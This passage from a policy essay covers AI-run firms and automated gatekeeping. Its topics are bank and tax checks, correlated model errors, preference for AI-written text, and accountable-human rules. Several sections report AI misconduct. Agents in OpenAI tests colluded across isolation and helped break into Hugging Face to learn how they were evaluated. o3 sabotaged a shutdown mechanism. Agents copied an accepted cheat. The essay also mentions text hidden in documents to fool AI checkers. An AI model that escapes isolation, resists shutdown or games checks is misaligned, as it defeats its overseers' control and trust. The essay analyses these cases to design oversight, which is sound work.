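Supervisors have automated some of their reading too. By 2024 the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, was using a program called Heimdall to read questionnaires about proposed bank directors. Heimdall flagged possible problems for staff, who still made the decisions.

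In *Reasoning agents enter the onboarding process for banks*, Patil, Bid and Basu (2026) expect banks to replace their separate, sequential checks with agents that coordinate the whole process. All three work for IBM, which sells AI to banks, so their forecast is partly a sales pitch.

People can lose influence over these checks long before software makes the final decision. An investigator who used to read a client's bank statements may now read an AI agent's summary of them. If the agent leaves out an odd payment, she has no reason to suspect anything.

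### Institutions that depend on people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing power. In their account, people keep economies and states roughly in line with human interests through deliberate acts, such as voting or boycotting a company, and through the influence they have because institutions need their work. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to educate its workers, and one that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

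If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken, even when every AI system does what its operator wants. Kulveit and colleagues observe that human officials apply even rigid laws with some discretion. Today, a bank that wanted to accept obviously fraudulent clients would need many employees to go along, and some might object or talk to a journalist. With automated checks, a manager could change every decision with one instruction.

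Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that institutions keep each other in check. For example, a parliament could require banks to keep human staff. They reply that companies can use their profits from automation to lobby parliament, and that governments have their own reasons to automate. Relying on the state for protection also leaves people more exposed if the state stops serving them.

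Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback loops that make things worse and leaves out resistance, although people have often organized against new technologies and changed their course. The congressional investigation of Delaware's plan is a small example of such resistance. The objection is strong where the harm is visible, as when a bank's software refuses someone a loan, but weaker for lax approvals, because hardly anyone will protest that a bank accepted a badly run bookkeeping firm.

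Automation would also remove less human judgment in some places than Kulveit and colleagues imply. Many of the banks in Findley and colleagues' experiments did not ask who owned the company, even though they had human staff. Replacing a clerk who follows a script with software that follows the same script changes little. The loss would be greater in a tax office where an inspector traces one entry through two years of payrolls because something about it bothers her.

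### A preference for AI-written text

Automated gatekeepers may also favour firms for reasons that people don't share. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each had a description written by a person and others written by five AI models. The same five models then acted as buyers or researchers and chose between a human description and an AI one, seeing each pair in both orders. Both descriptions were of the same item, so a consistent preference had to come from the text.

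| Item | AI models chose GPT-4's text | People chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

People also preferred GPT-4's text for papers and films, so some of the models' preference may reflect better writing. The large gap for products is harder to explain that way. But only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, and the models are now several generations old. The gap for films disappeared with text from the weaker GPT-3.5.

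Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the results to test whether each model favoured its own writing. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than text quality and the models' general preference for AI writing would predict (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The experiment could easily have missed an effect of two or three points, but probably not one of five. A supplier could therefore write one description that appeals to many buying agents without knowing which model each one uses.

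The University of Maryland's Smith School (2026) describes research by Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang in which models that screened job applicants tended to prefer résumés written by the same model. Hiring may differ from bank checks, but if banks' models behaved like this, an AI-run firm would gain by finding out which model its bank uses.

Either preference would help AI-run firms without making them easier for people to understand. The firms would not have to change anything, since their agents already write this way. A human bookkeeper would have to pay for access to an AI model to compete, and Laurito and colleagues compare that price to a "gate tax".

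### Different models that make the same mistakes

A bank worried about one model's blind spots could use a second model to check the first. Suppose each model misses 10% of fraudulent applications. Both would miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent, but about 6% if the mistakes had a correlation of 0.56. With that correlation, the second model would catch less than half of the fraud the first one missed.

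That correlation comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judged which of two AI-written answers was better in 400 cases where the right choice was known. Each judge was right in 91% to 93% of cases, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

The following formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth, where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors:

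independent judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For Hossain and colleagues' three judges, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs, the right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges, compared with 5.8 for human annotators. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

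Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most people read differently. Even then, a bank that wants to know what people would accept has a problem if the models differ from people in the same way.

Regulators and banks that use better models may be more likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. People would probably also agree more often than that, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

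Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrates weaker models, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. If the tax office's checker runs on a similar model to the bookkeeping firm's, it may make the same mistake of classifying the café's waiters as self-employed, and approve the return. The two sets of records would then agree, without anyone having tried to deceive the tax office.

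Shared mistakes can also shut out good firms. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the simulation does not show that 20% were treated unfairly. But an honest AI-run firm with an unusual structure could similarly be refused by all 20 banks it applies to.

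Researchers disagree about how much harm a shared algorithm does. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can be the best choice for each user and still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that most objections to a single algorithm fail. It accepts that several algorithms provide more information than one, as long as the single algorithm is no better than any of them.

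Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker, openly available ones. This panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for a panel of three leading models, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate (91.5% versus 93.3%). A bank that wants the fewest mistakes this year might choose the three similar models, even though a trick that fools one will often fool the others.

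### Selecting on a score that firms can game

An automated check relies on a score rather than on the quality the score is supposed to measure. Suppose a bank's software scores how well applicants control their AI agents and accepts the top 10%. If scores are normally distributed, the accepted firms' scores average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. If true quality is also normally distributed, the accepted firms' average quality, in standard deviations above the mean, is 1.755 times the correlation between score and quality.

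With a correlation of 0.8 between score and quality, the accepted firms' quality averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and about 2% of them are worse than the average applicant. If gaming lowers the correlation to 0.3, their average quality falls to 0.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the share worse than the average applicant rises to about 29%. The bank still accepts the same number of firms, and their scores are just as high.

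A stricter pass mark is a poor substitute for a better score.

| Share of applicants accepted | Average quality, correlation 0.8 | Average quality, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.1% | 2.7 | 1.0 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the bank could accept only about four applicants in a million if it wanted firms as good as the top 10% were before.

The correlation between score and quality falls because some firms game the score much more than others, and the bank then selects those firms. If every firm improved its paperwork by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. Suppose everything besides quality that affects the score is independent of quality. At a correlation of 0.8, the accepted firms average 1.1 standard deviations above the mean on these other influences. At 0.3 they average 1.7, so the bank is selecting mainly for skill at passing its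 check.

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to organizations. Leaving out changes inside firms, it becomes

change in average quality = Cov(w, q) / average w

Here q is a firm's quality, w is its fitness (its contribution to the next generation of firms), and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two vary together. In the bank example, w is 1 for an accepted firm and 0 for a rejected one, so average w is 0.1. The covariance is 0.14 before the gaming and 0.053 after it, and dividing by average w gives the same 1.4 and 0.5. If fitness had no relation to quality, the covariance would be zero, and the bank could reject almost everyone without improving the population.

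### What automated checks do better

Automated checks should be compared with the checks people carry out now, some of which are bad. A score with a correlation of 0.3 could improve on Gujarat's old audits, or on the procedures of a bank that accepts a passport without checking whose it is.

Software can also check everything, including the rare violations that a random sample would probably miss. Suppose a program examines all three million entries in a firm's yearly log, and 300 of them are violations. If it catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other entries, it produces 270 correct flags and about 3,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. One person could still review all the flags, at about 13 per working day, and would be judging cases that no person would otherwise have seen.

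An automated check costs little to repeat, so a tax office could check a small bookkeeping firm every week instead of once every several years. Each time, it could compare the firm's entries with outside records such as bank payments, which would make the firm's score correlate more closely with its real conduct.

Software also cannot be swayed by a bribe, or by the extra payment that made some company-formation agents less careful about identification. A firm that wants to influence an AI checker has to manipulate it instead, perhaps with text hidden in a document. This could be cheaper than bribery. An official who takes a bribe may want another one next year, and bribing her does not influence her colleagues, whereas text that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the rest. But once the bank discovers the trick, it can correct every copy at once and recheck every past application.

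### Keeping automated gatekeepers answerable

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) argues that developers need to design the rules among AI agents as well as the agents themselves. It opens with a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them helped break into systems at the AI company Hugging Face to learn how OpenAI was evaluating them. A bank that uses several agents to check each other's decisions would have to make sure they cannot collude.

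Törnberg proposes seven principles and develops them for scientific research by AI agents. Several would transfer fairly directly to banks. People would set the goals and the acceptable risks, and the agents would choose how to pursue the goals. Each agent would have an identifiable person or organization behind it, and a record would show what the agent did and which model it used.

Törnberg also wants reviewers to come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and to record their judgments before seeing anyone else's. This would prevent the kind of copying that Vaid found among agents that could see each other's work, but it would not remove mistakes the models already share. In Hossain and colleagues' data, errors were about as strongly correlated among leading models from different companies as among three models from Google. A bank would get more independent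 evidence from a different kind of check, such as a phone call to one of the firm's clients.

Another principle is that people affected by a decision can challenge it before an independent reviewer. A firm has reason to appeal if a bank wrongly rejects it but not if the bank wrongly accepts it, so appeals by applicants would correct only wrongful rejections and could make the bank more lenient over time. To correct wrongful approvals, the bank would also have to hear from people such as the café's waiters, who were never its clients and may not know which bank the bookkeeping firm uses.

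Törnberg proposes experiments that put identical groups of AI agents under different rules, because rules taken from human institutions may not work for them. Törnberg also designed and runs MoltJournal, a journal that puts five of the principles into practice for AI researchers. It illustrates those principles but is not yet evidence that they work.

Banks could start with a simpler test. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted cases to measure how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share. A bank could have people thoroughly investigate 50 randomly chosen applicants each year and compare their findings with the software's scores. That would be enough to notice if the correlation between the two fell from 0.8 to 0.3. But the sample would have to include firms that the software rejected, and the bank would have to let some of them open an account to see how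 they behave.

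## Requiring an accountable human

If a bank's investigators find that an AI-run bookkeeping firm has recorded hundreds of waiters as self-employed, they need someone who can correct the agents and who stands to lose something if the mistakes continue. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that the law should guarantee such a person by requiring every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does.

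### Companies that nobody can imprison

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, call an AI-run company a "machine corporation". Markovic (2026) explains in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that if such a company breaks the law, a court can fine or dissolve it but has nobody to send to prison.

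Agents that care only about profit treat a fine as just another expense, and an owner who fakes compliance may do the same. A human manager might refuse to break the law even when it would be profitable, because getting caught could also mean prison.

In practice the difference is probably smaller, because few managers go to prison for what their companies do, and some large companies have paid repeated fines. Prosecutors can also charge an owner who tells agents to break the law. The real gap arises when agents break the law without the owner's orders or knowledge.

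Hoel and Aguirre also worry about copying. They imagine thousands of machine corporations registered in the Marshall Islands and trading in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group files several court challenges at once, moves its assets to sister companies and sets up new ones. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes an earlier estimate that forming a company can take as little as an hour and $70, at which price a thousand spare companies would cost $70,000.

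Prosecutors would also have trouble with evidence. A company's guilt often depends on what its employees intended. In a machine corporation, the evidence of intent would be in logs of the agents' reasoning, which could run to millions of documents, possibly in a format people can't read. At least four American states prohibit AI personhood, but those bans offer little protection because a machine corporation is legally an ordinary company. *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (Hoel, 2026) adds that an AI running a company can use all the company's rights, including its right to spend money on elections.

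Besides requiring an accountable human, Hoel and Aguirre propose a national register that ties each AI agent to a human supervisor, much as a number plate ties a car to its keeper. They would ban AI reasoning that people can't read and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability. They also suggest that new FATF standards could cut machine corporations off from banks. Markovic reports that they have not resolved how far one country can restrict companies formed in another, or how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human.

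### Bank managers in Britain

The nearest existing model is the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Regulators now approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out what that manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for the area where it happened, but they must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years.

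The former chief information officer of the bank TSB was in a position close to that of someone who answers for AI agents. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system built by a sister company, and many customers lost access to their money. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined him £81,620 because he had too easily accepted the sister company's assurances that it was ready. He had not built the system, but he could have asked for better evidence. An owner who relies only on the agents' reports that every payroll is correct would be making much the same mistake.

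It is hard to tell how much the regime has changed banks. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it had improved individual behaviour. But firms have a reason to tell their supervisor that its rules work, and the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime. Regulators have fined few managers. If the regime works, it probably works mainly by making managers ask more questions, though some managers may only be collecting documents to prove that they asked.

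Parliament planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the requirement before it took effect. That requirement would be better suited to AI-run firms, because the owner, not the regulator, holds the logs.

### Signed accounts in the United States

Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of every American listed company to certify its accounts. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the act was willful.

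Early evidence on whether a signature makes accounts more believable was mixed. In the summer of 2002, the American market regulator ordered executives of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) found that share prices hardly reacted to whether executives certified. Beverly Hirtle (2006) looked only at bank holding companies and found that their shares rose when executives certified. Investors may have learned something from the banks' certifications, because bank loans are hard to judge from outside, but very little from those of other companies.

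Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that after the Act, companies manipulated their profits less through accounting estimates and more through real decisions, such as cutting research to hit a target. The Act also changed much else, and the Enron scandal had frightened people, so the signatures may have had little to do with this shift. Still, if an accountable human signs for one kind of record, misconduct could move into another.

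Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the certification rule. The fraud at the hospital company exceeded $2 billion, and five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. The owner of an AI-run firm could make the same argument more convincingly, since the owner may never have met anyone who could have told them about the fraud.

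### When the defendant blames the AI

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$800. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats the case as a direct refusal to separate an AI system from the company that uses it.

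California adopted a similar principle in AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't escape a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The law is too new for anyone to know its effects. It also doesn't require a human defendant, so a café that wins its case against a bookkeeping company with little money could still collect very little.

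Even Argentina's bill for "non-human corporations" requires some human involvement. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that the bill's most autonomous kind of company still needs a human legal representative to sign whatever requires a person's signature. It also needs a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, though that liability apparently wouldn't cover harm the company did five years later.

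| Rule | Human it identifies | Control it expects | What that human risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Managers whom regulators have approved | Authority over a defined part of the bank | A fine or a ban, and prison for recklessly causing a bank to fail |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | The chief executive and chief financial officer | Responsibility for the accounts and the checks behind them | Prison for knowingly certifying a false report |
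| AB 316 | Nobody | None | Nothing, unless he or she is the defendant |
| Argentina's bill | A legal representative and a promoter | Signing for the company | The promoter owes the debts from its formation |

The British and American rules apply to large organizations, where the named person usually has real power, a good salary and a career to lose. A small AI-run firm could satisfy the same wording by naming somebody who has none of these.

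### Names for hire

Company owners have hired such people as nominee directors for decades. In 2012 the *Guardian* and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists identified 28 nominees who had together lent their names to more than 21,500 companies, an average of about 770 each.

In December 2009, Thai officials found about 35 tons of North Korean weapons on a plane in Bangkok. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, and its listed director worked at a Burger King in Auckland. New Zealand later required companies to have at least one director who lives in New Zealand or, in some cases, Australia. This director lived in Auckland and would have met that requirement. The rule made directors easier to find but gave them no more control over their companies.

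A nominee has even less to do in an AI-run firm. The agents write the documents, explain them and fill in the forms, so the nominee does little more than click. If the owner is another company or is abroad, the police may find only the nominee, who can truthfully say he knows nothing.

Auditors and ship's captains are also paid to take responsibility, but a captain has the power to refuse to sail. A nominee who refuses to sign just loses the job to someone more obliging. A rule could make nominees harder to replace by requiring anyone who resigns or loses the post to tell the regulator why.

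### Blame without control

Even a real director who wants to do the job properly may be unable to. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the reputation of the system and its makers.

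One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots mishandled the plane. Many accounts blamed the pilots. She points out that years of reliable automation had given them little practice at flying by hand, which they then had to do during an emergency.

Sometimes the person who takes the blame is partly at fault. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the software had failed to recognize her as a pedestrian, but the safety driver had also been watching a video on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had a real chance to brake, but the arrangement relied on her to stay alert through hours in which nothing happened, which people are known to do badly.

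Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) extends this criticism to the law. Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government and found that the evidence doesn't support their main assumption, which is that people can do this effectively. People often fail to notice an algorithm's mistakes, and they may override it when it is right. The policies can then do harm by reassuring the public about a faulty tool and shifting blame from the agency that bought it to the clerk who uses it.

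Accountability for AI-run firms could fail in this way simply because one person has too many decisions to review. Suppose one person answers for 1,000 firms, and each firm makes 100 decisions a day that deserve human review. In an eight-hour day (28,800 seconds) without breaks, that person would have about 0.3 seconds for each of the 100,000 decisions.

Green would require an agency to provide evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before the agency uses it. A regulator could require the same of an AI-run firm, for example by adding 50 faulty payrolls to those the firm's accountable human reviews. If that person caught only three, they would not be effectively supervising payroll, even if their review looked conscientious.

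### Whether punishing owners changes what agents do

Arbel and colleagues want identifiable humans to own A-corps, but they say that holding those owners liable will not be enough. In their example, a Wal-Mart employee goes on a murderous rampage and the law can punish only Wal-Mart. The company may have had no way to foresee the rampage, but the employee could have prevented it by not carrying it out.

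They think owners of AI agents will often be in Wal-Mart's position. An owner can choose a good model, write careful instructions and still not know how the agent will interpret them. Monitoring every decision would cost more than the agent saves. Punishing the owner then deters nothing, so the penalty has to reach the AI. An A-corp would allow this, because a court could take money that its agents need. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) compares this to the invention of the corporation, which gave people a named body they could sue, with assets of its own, once business had outgrown individual traders.

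Arbel and colleagues also observe that owners who risk liability will prefer agents whose acts are hard to trace back to their owners. Heavier penalties for humans could therefore lead to more concealment.

They overlook that an owner can always leave the agent switched off. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that liability for harm nobody could have prevented still affects how much of a dangerous activity people undertake. Suppose an agent earns its owner $30,000 a year and causes $50,000 of harm to others on average, even with perfect supervision. An owner who is liable only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented pays nothing and keeps the agent running. An owner who is liable for all the harm loses $20,000 a year and has a reason to stop using the agent, run it less or find a safer one.

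This works only if the owner can pay, and it can discourage useful agents whose benefits go mostly to other people. But it means that the owner shouldn't be excused just because they couldn't have prevented the harm.

It is also uncertain how well a penalty on an AI would work. In their earlier article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein concede that an advanced AI that already expects its developer to shut it down has little more to lose from a sanction. They would give such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that the systems have something worth protecting. Hoel answers that rights are freedom from control, so each one makes an AI harder to correct. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) adds a more practical objection. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, and the victim could get nothing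 if the car had no assets.

Current agents respond somewhat to consequences. In Vaid's experiments, fewer agents copied an accepted cheat when told that an audit had reversed it, but most still did. A fine on one company also does not change the model it uses, which thousands of other firms may be using. The developer can retrain that model, so a penalty that reaches the developer seems a better way to "reach the AI" than one that empties a small firm's account.

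The dispute is easier to settle if compensation and punishment are considered separately. It is fair to require an owner who keeps the profits to pay for harm, even if no supervision would have prevented it. Prison makes sense only for someone who could have acted differently. If the law threatened prison regardless, the people willing to serve as the accountable human would mostly be those with nothing to lose.

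### The power to stop the firm

An accountable human therefore has to be able to act differently, and at least to stop the agents. Legal authority to do so is not much use unless the person can also cut off the firm's AI model, servers and payments without the agents' help.

The state's power to dissolve a corporation is not enough either, although *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* treats it as a ready-made off-switch. Dissolution ends the company's right to trade, but the software can keep running without a company. *Human Indignity* quotes a warning that revoking one copy's charter or seizing another's assets would have no effect on a third.

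The agents may also resist being shut down. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to allow "the machine" rather than "yourself" to be shut down. Labs have long since replaced o3, and newer models may behave differently, but an owner should know before an emergency whether the agents will allow a shutdown.

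A yearly drill would be a better test than the sworn statement in Delaware's draft bill. The named person would stop the agents without warning them and keep the business running for a day while an inspector watched. Keeping it running matters because an abrupt stop can also do harm. If the bookkeeping firm shuts down on payday, the waiters don't get their wages, and someone who knows this will hesitate to stop the agents. An AI-run care home would need staff who could take over at once.

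### How many firms one person can answer for

Some countries already limit how many companies one person can direct. India allows 20 and Ireland 25, with exceptions. For AI-run firms the right limit depends on how much the person has to read. Suppose a competent supervisor costs $100,000 a year and needs two minutes to check each decision properly, and so can check 240 a day.

| Share of decisions the person checks | Firms one person can cover, at 100 decisions a day each | Yearly cost per firm |
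|---|---|---|
| All | 2.4 | $41,700 |
| 10% | 24 | $4,170 |
| 1% | 240 | $417 |
| 0.1% | 2,400 | $42 |

Checking every decision would eliminate much of the cost advantage of using agents. Checking one in a thousand costs less than a month's phone bill but would miss almost everything unusual. A limit of about 20 firms corresponds to checking roughly a tenth of their decisions, which seems reasonable for work like payroll. Software could flag the decisions most worth reading, but the person would then depend on it to flag the right ones.

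A cap on the number of firms is also easy to evade, because the owner can merge 1,000 firms into one that takes 100,000 decisions a day. The law would have to limit how much work one person answers for and require a second person, with the same powers, once a firm exceeds that limit. Large human-run companies already do this when they appoint more managers.

### Money behind the name

Someone with no savings can truthfully accept unlimited liability. A minimum capital requirement or compulsory insurance would let the café and its waiters collect something, whoever the director was.

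Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) describes a weakness in this idea. Because AI-run companies cost almost nothing to create, owners can split one business into many thinly funded ones. If a bookkeeping firm with $1 million in capital splits into 20 firms with $50,000 each, a client who loses $400,000 can recover only $50,000. Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, would pool liability across all companies under common control, so the client could claim the whole $400,000.

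Pooling fails if all 20 firms run on one AI model with the same defect. If each firm costs its clients $400,000 in the same month, the losses total $8 million and the pool pays an eighth of that. An insurer with thousands of such customers would have the same problem on a larger scale, since insurance depends on most customers not claiming at once.

Ordinary solvency rules may do little to prevent this. European insurers, for instance, must hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years, so they needn't hold capital against a shared defect that has a 0.4% chance of causing a disaster each year. A developer who reduced that chance to 0.1% would save clients a great deal without lowering anyone's required capital. Zucca would therefore make developers liable for harm from defects in their models and have them hold capital to pay for it. By his calculation, they should bear nearly all of the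 loss that the firms using the model can't pay, whereas banks that package loans into securities have to keep only 5% of the risk.

This would make AI models more expensive, and a developer might refuse to sell to AI-run firms. But the developer could also charge less to firms with a competent supervisor, which would give owners a reason to appoint one even if no inspector visits.

### No bank account without a named person

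Hoel and Aguirre's suggestion about banks would be the strongest way to enforce the requirement, because a firm that ignored it couldn't easily be paid. Besides recording a person's name, banks would have to start verifying that the person can stop the agents, perhaps by having him or her freeze the account from a separate device before the first payment goes out.

A bank can't see how many firms a person answers for at other banks. If a nominee had 1,000 firms spread evenly across 50 banks, each bank would see a director of only 20. The banks would need a shared register of accountable humans, in addition to the register of agents that Hoel and Aguirre propose.

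The banks would also need a reason to check, because many in the shell-company tests did not ask who owned the company. A rule could make a bank pay part of a firm's unpaid damages if the bank opened the firm's account without a valid named person. That would give banks a stronger reason to check than a fine would, because the amount they owed would grow with the harm. It could also make banks refuse honest AI-run firms that look slightly risky, so a firm with a capable supervisor and proper insurance would need a right to an account somewhere.

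American law already partly requires human managers, since the managers of a corporation must be natural persons. Other kinds of firm, such as LLCs, can have another company as their manager. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* defends this distinction because corporations are more consequential, and would allow AI managers in private, noncorporate firms. A human requirement limited to corporations would miss most small AI-run businesses, including the bookkeeping firm. A rule tied to bank accounts would cover them whatever their legal form.

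It would also partly answer the question about foreign companies. A company from the Marshall Islands that sells to American cafés needs American banks to send it the cafés' payments, and those banks could refuse. Arbel and colleagues think controlling access to computing power could give governments similar leverage.
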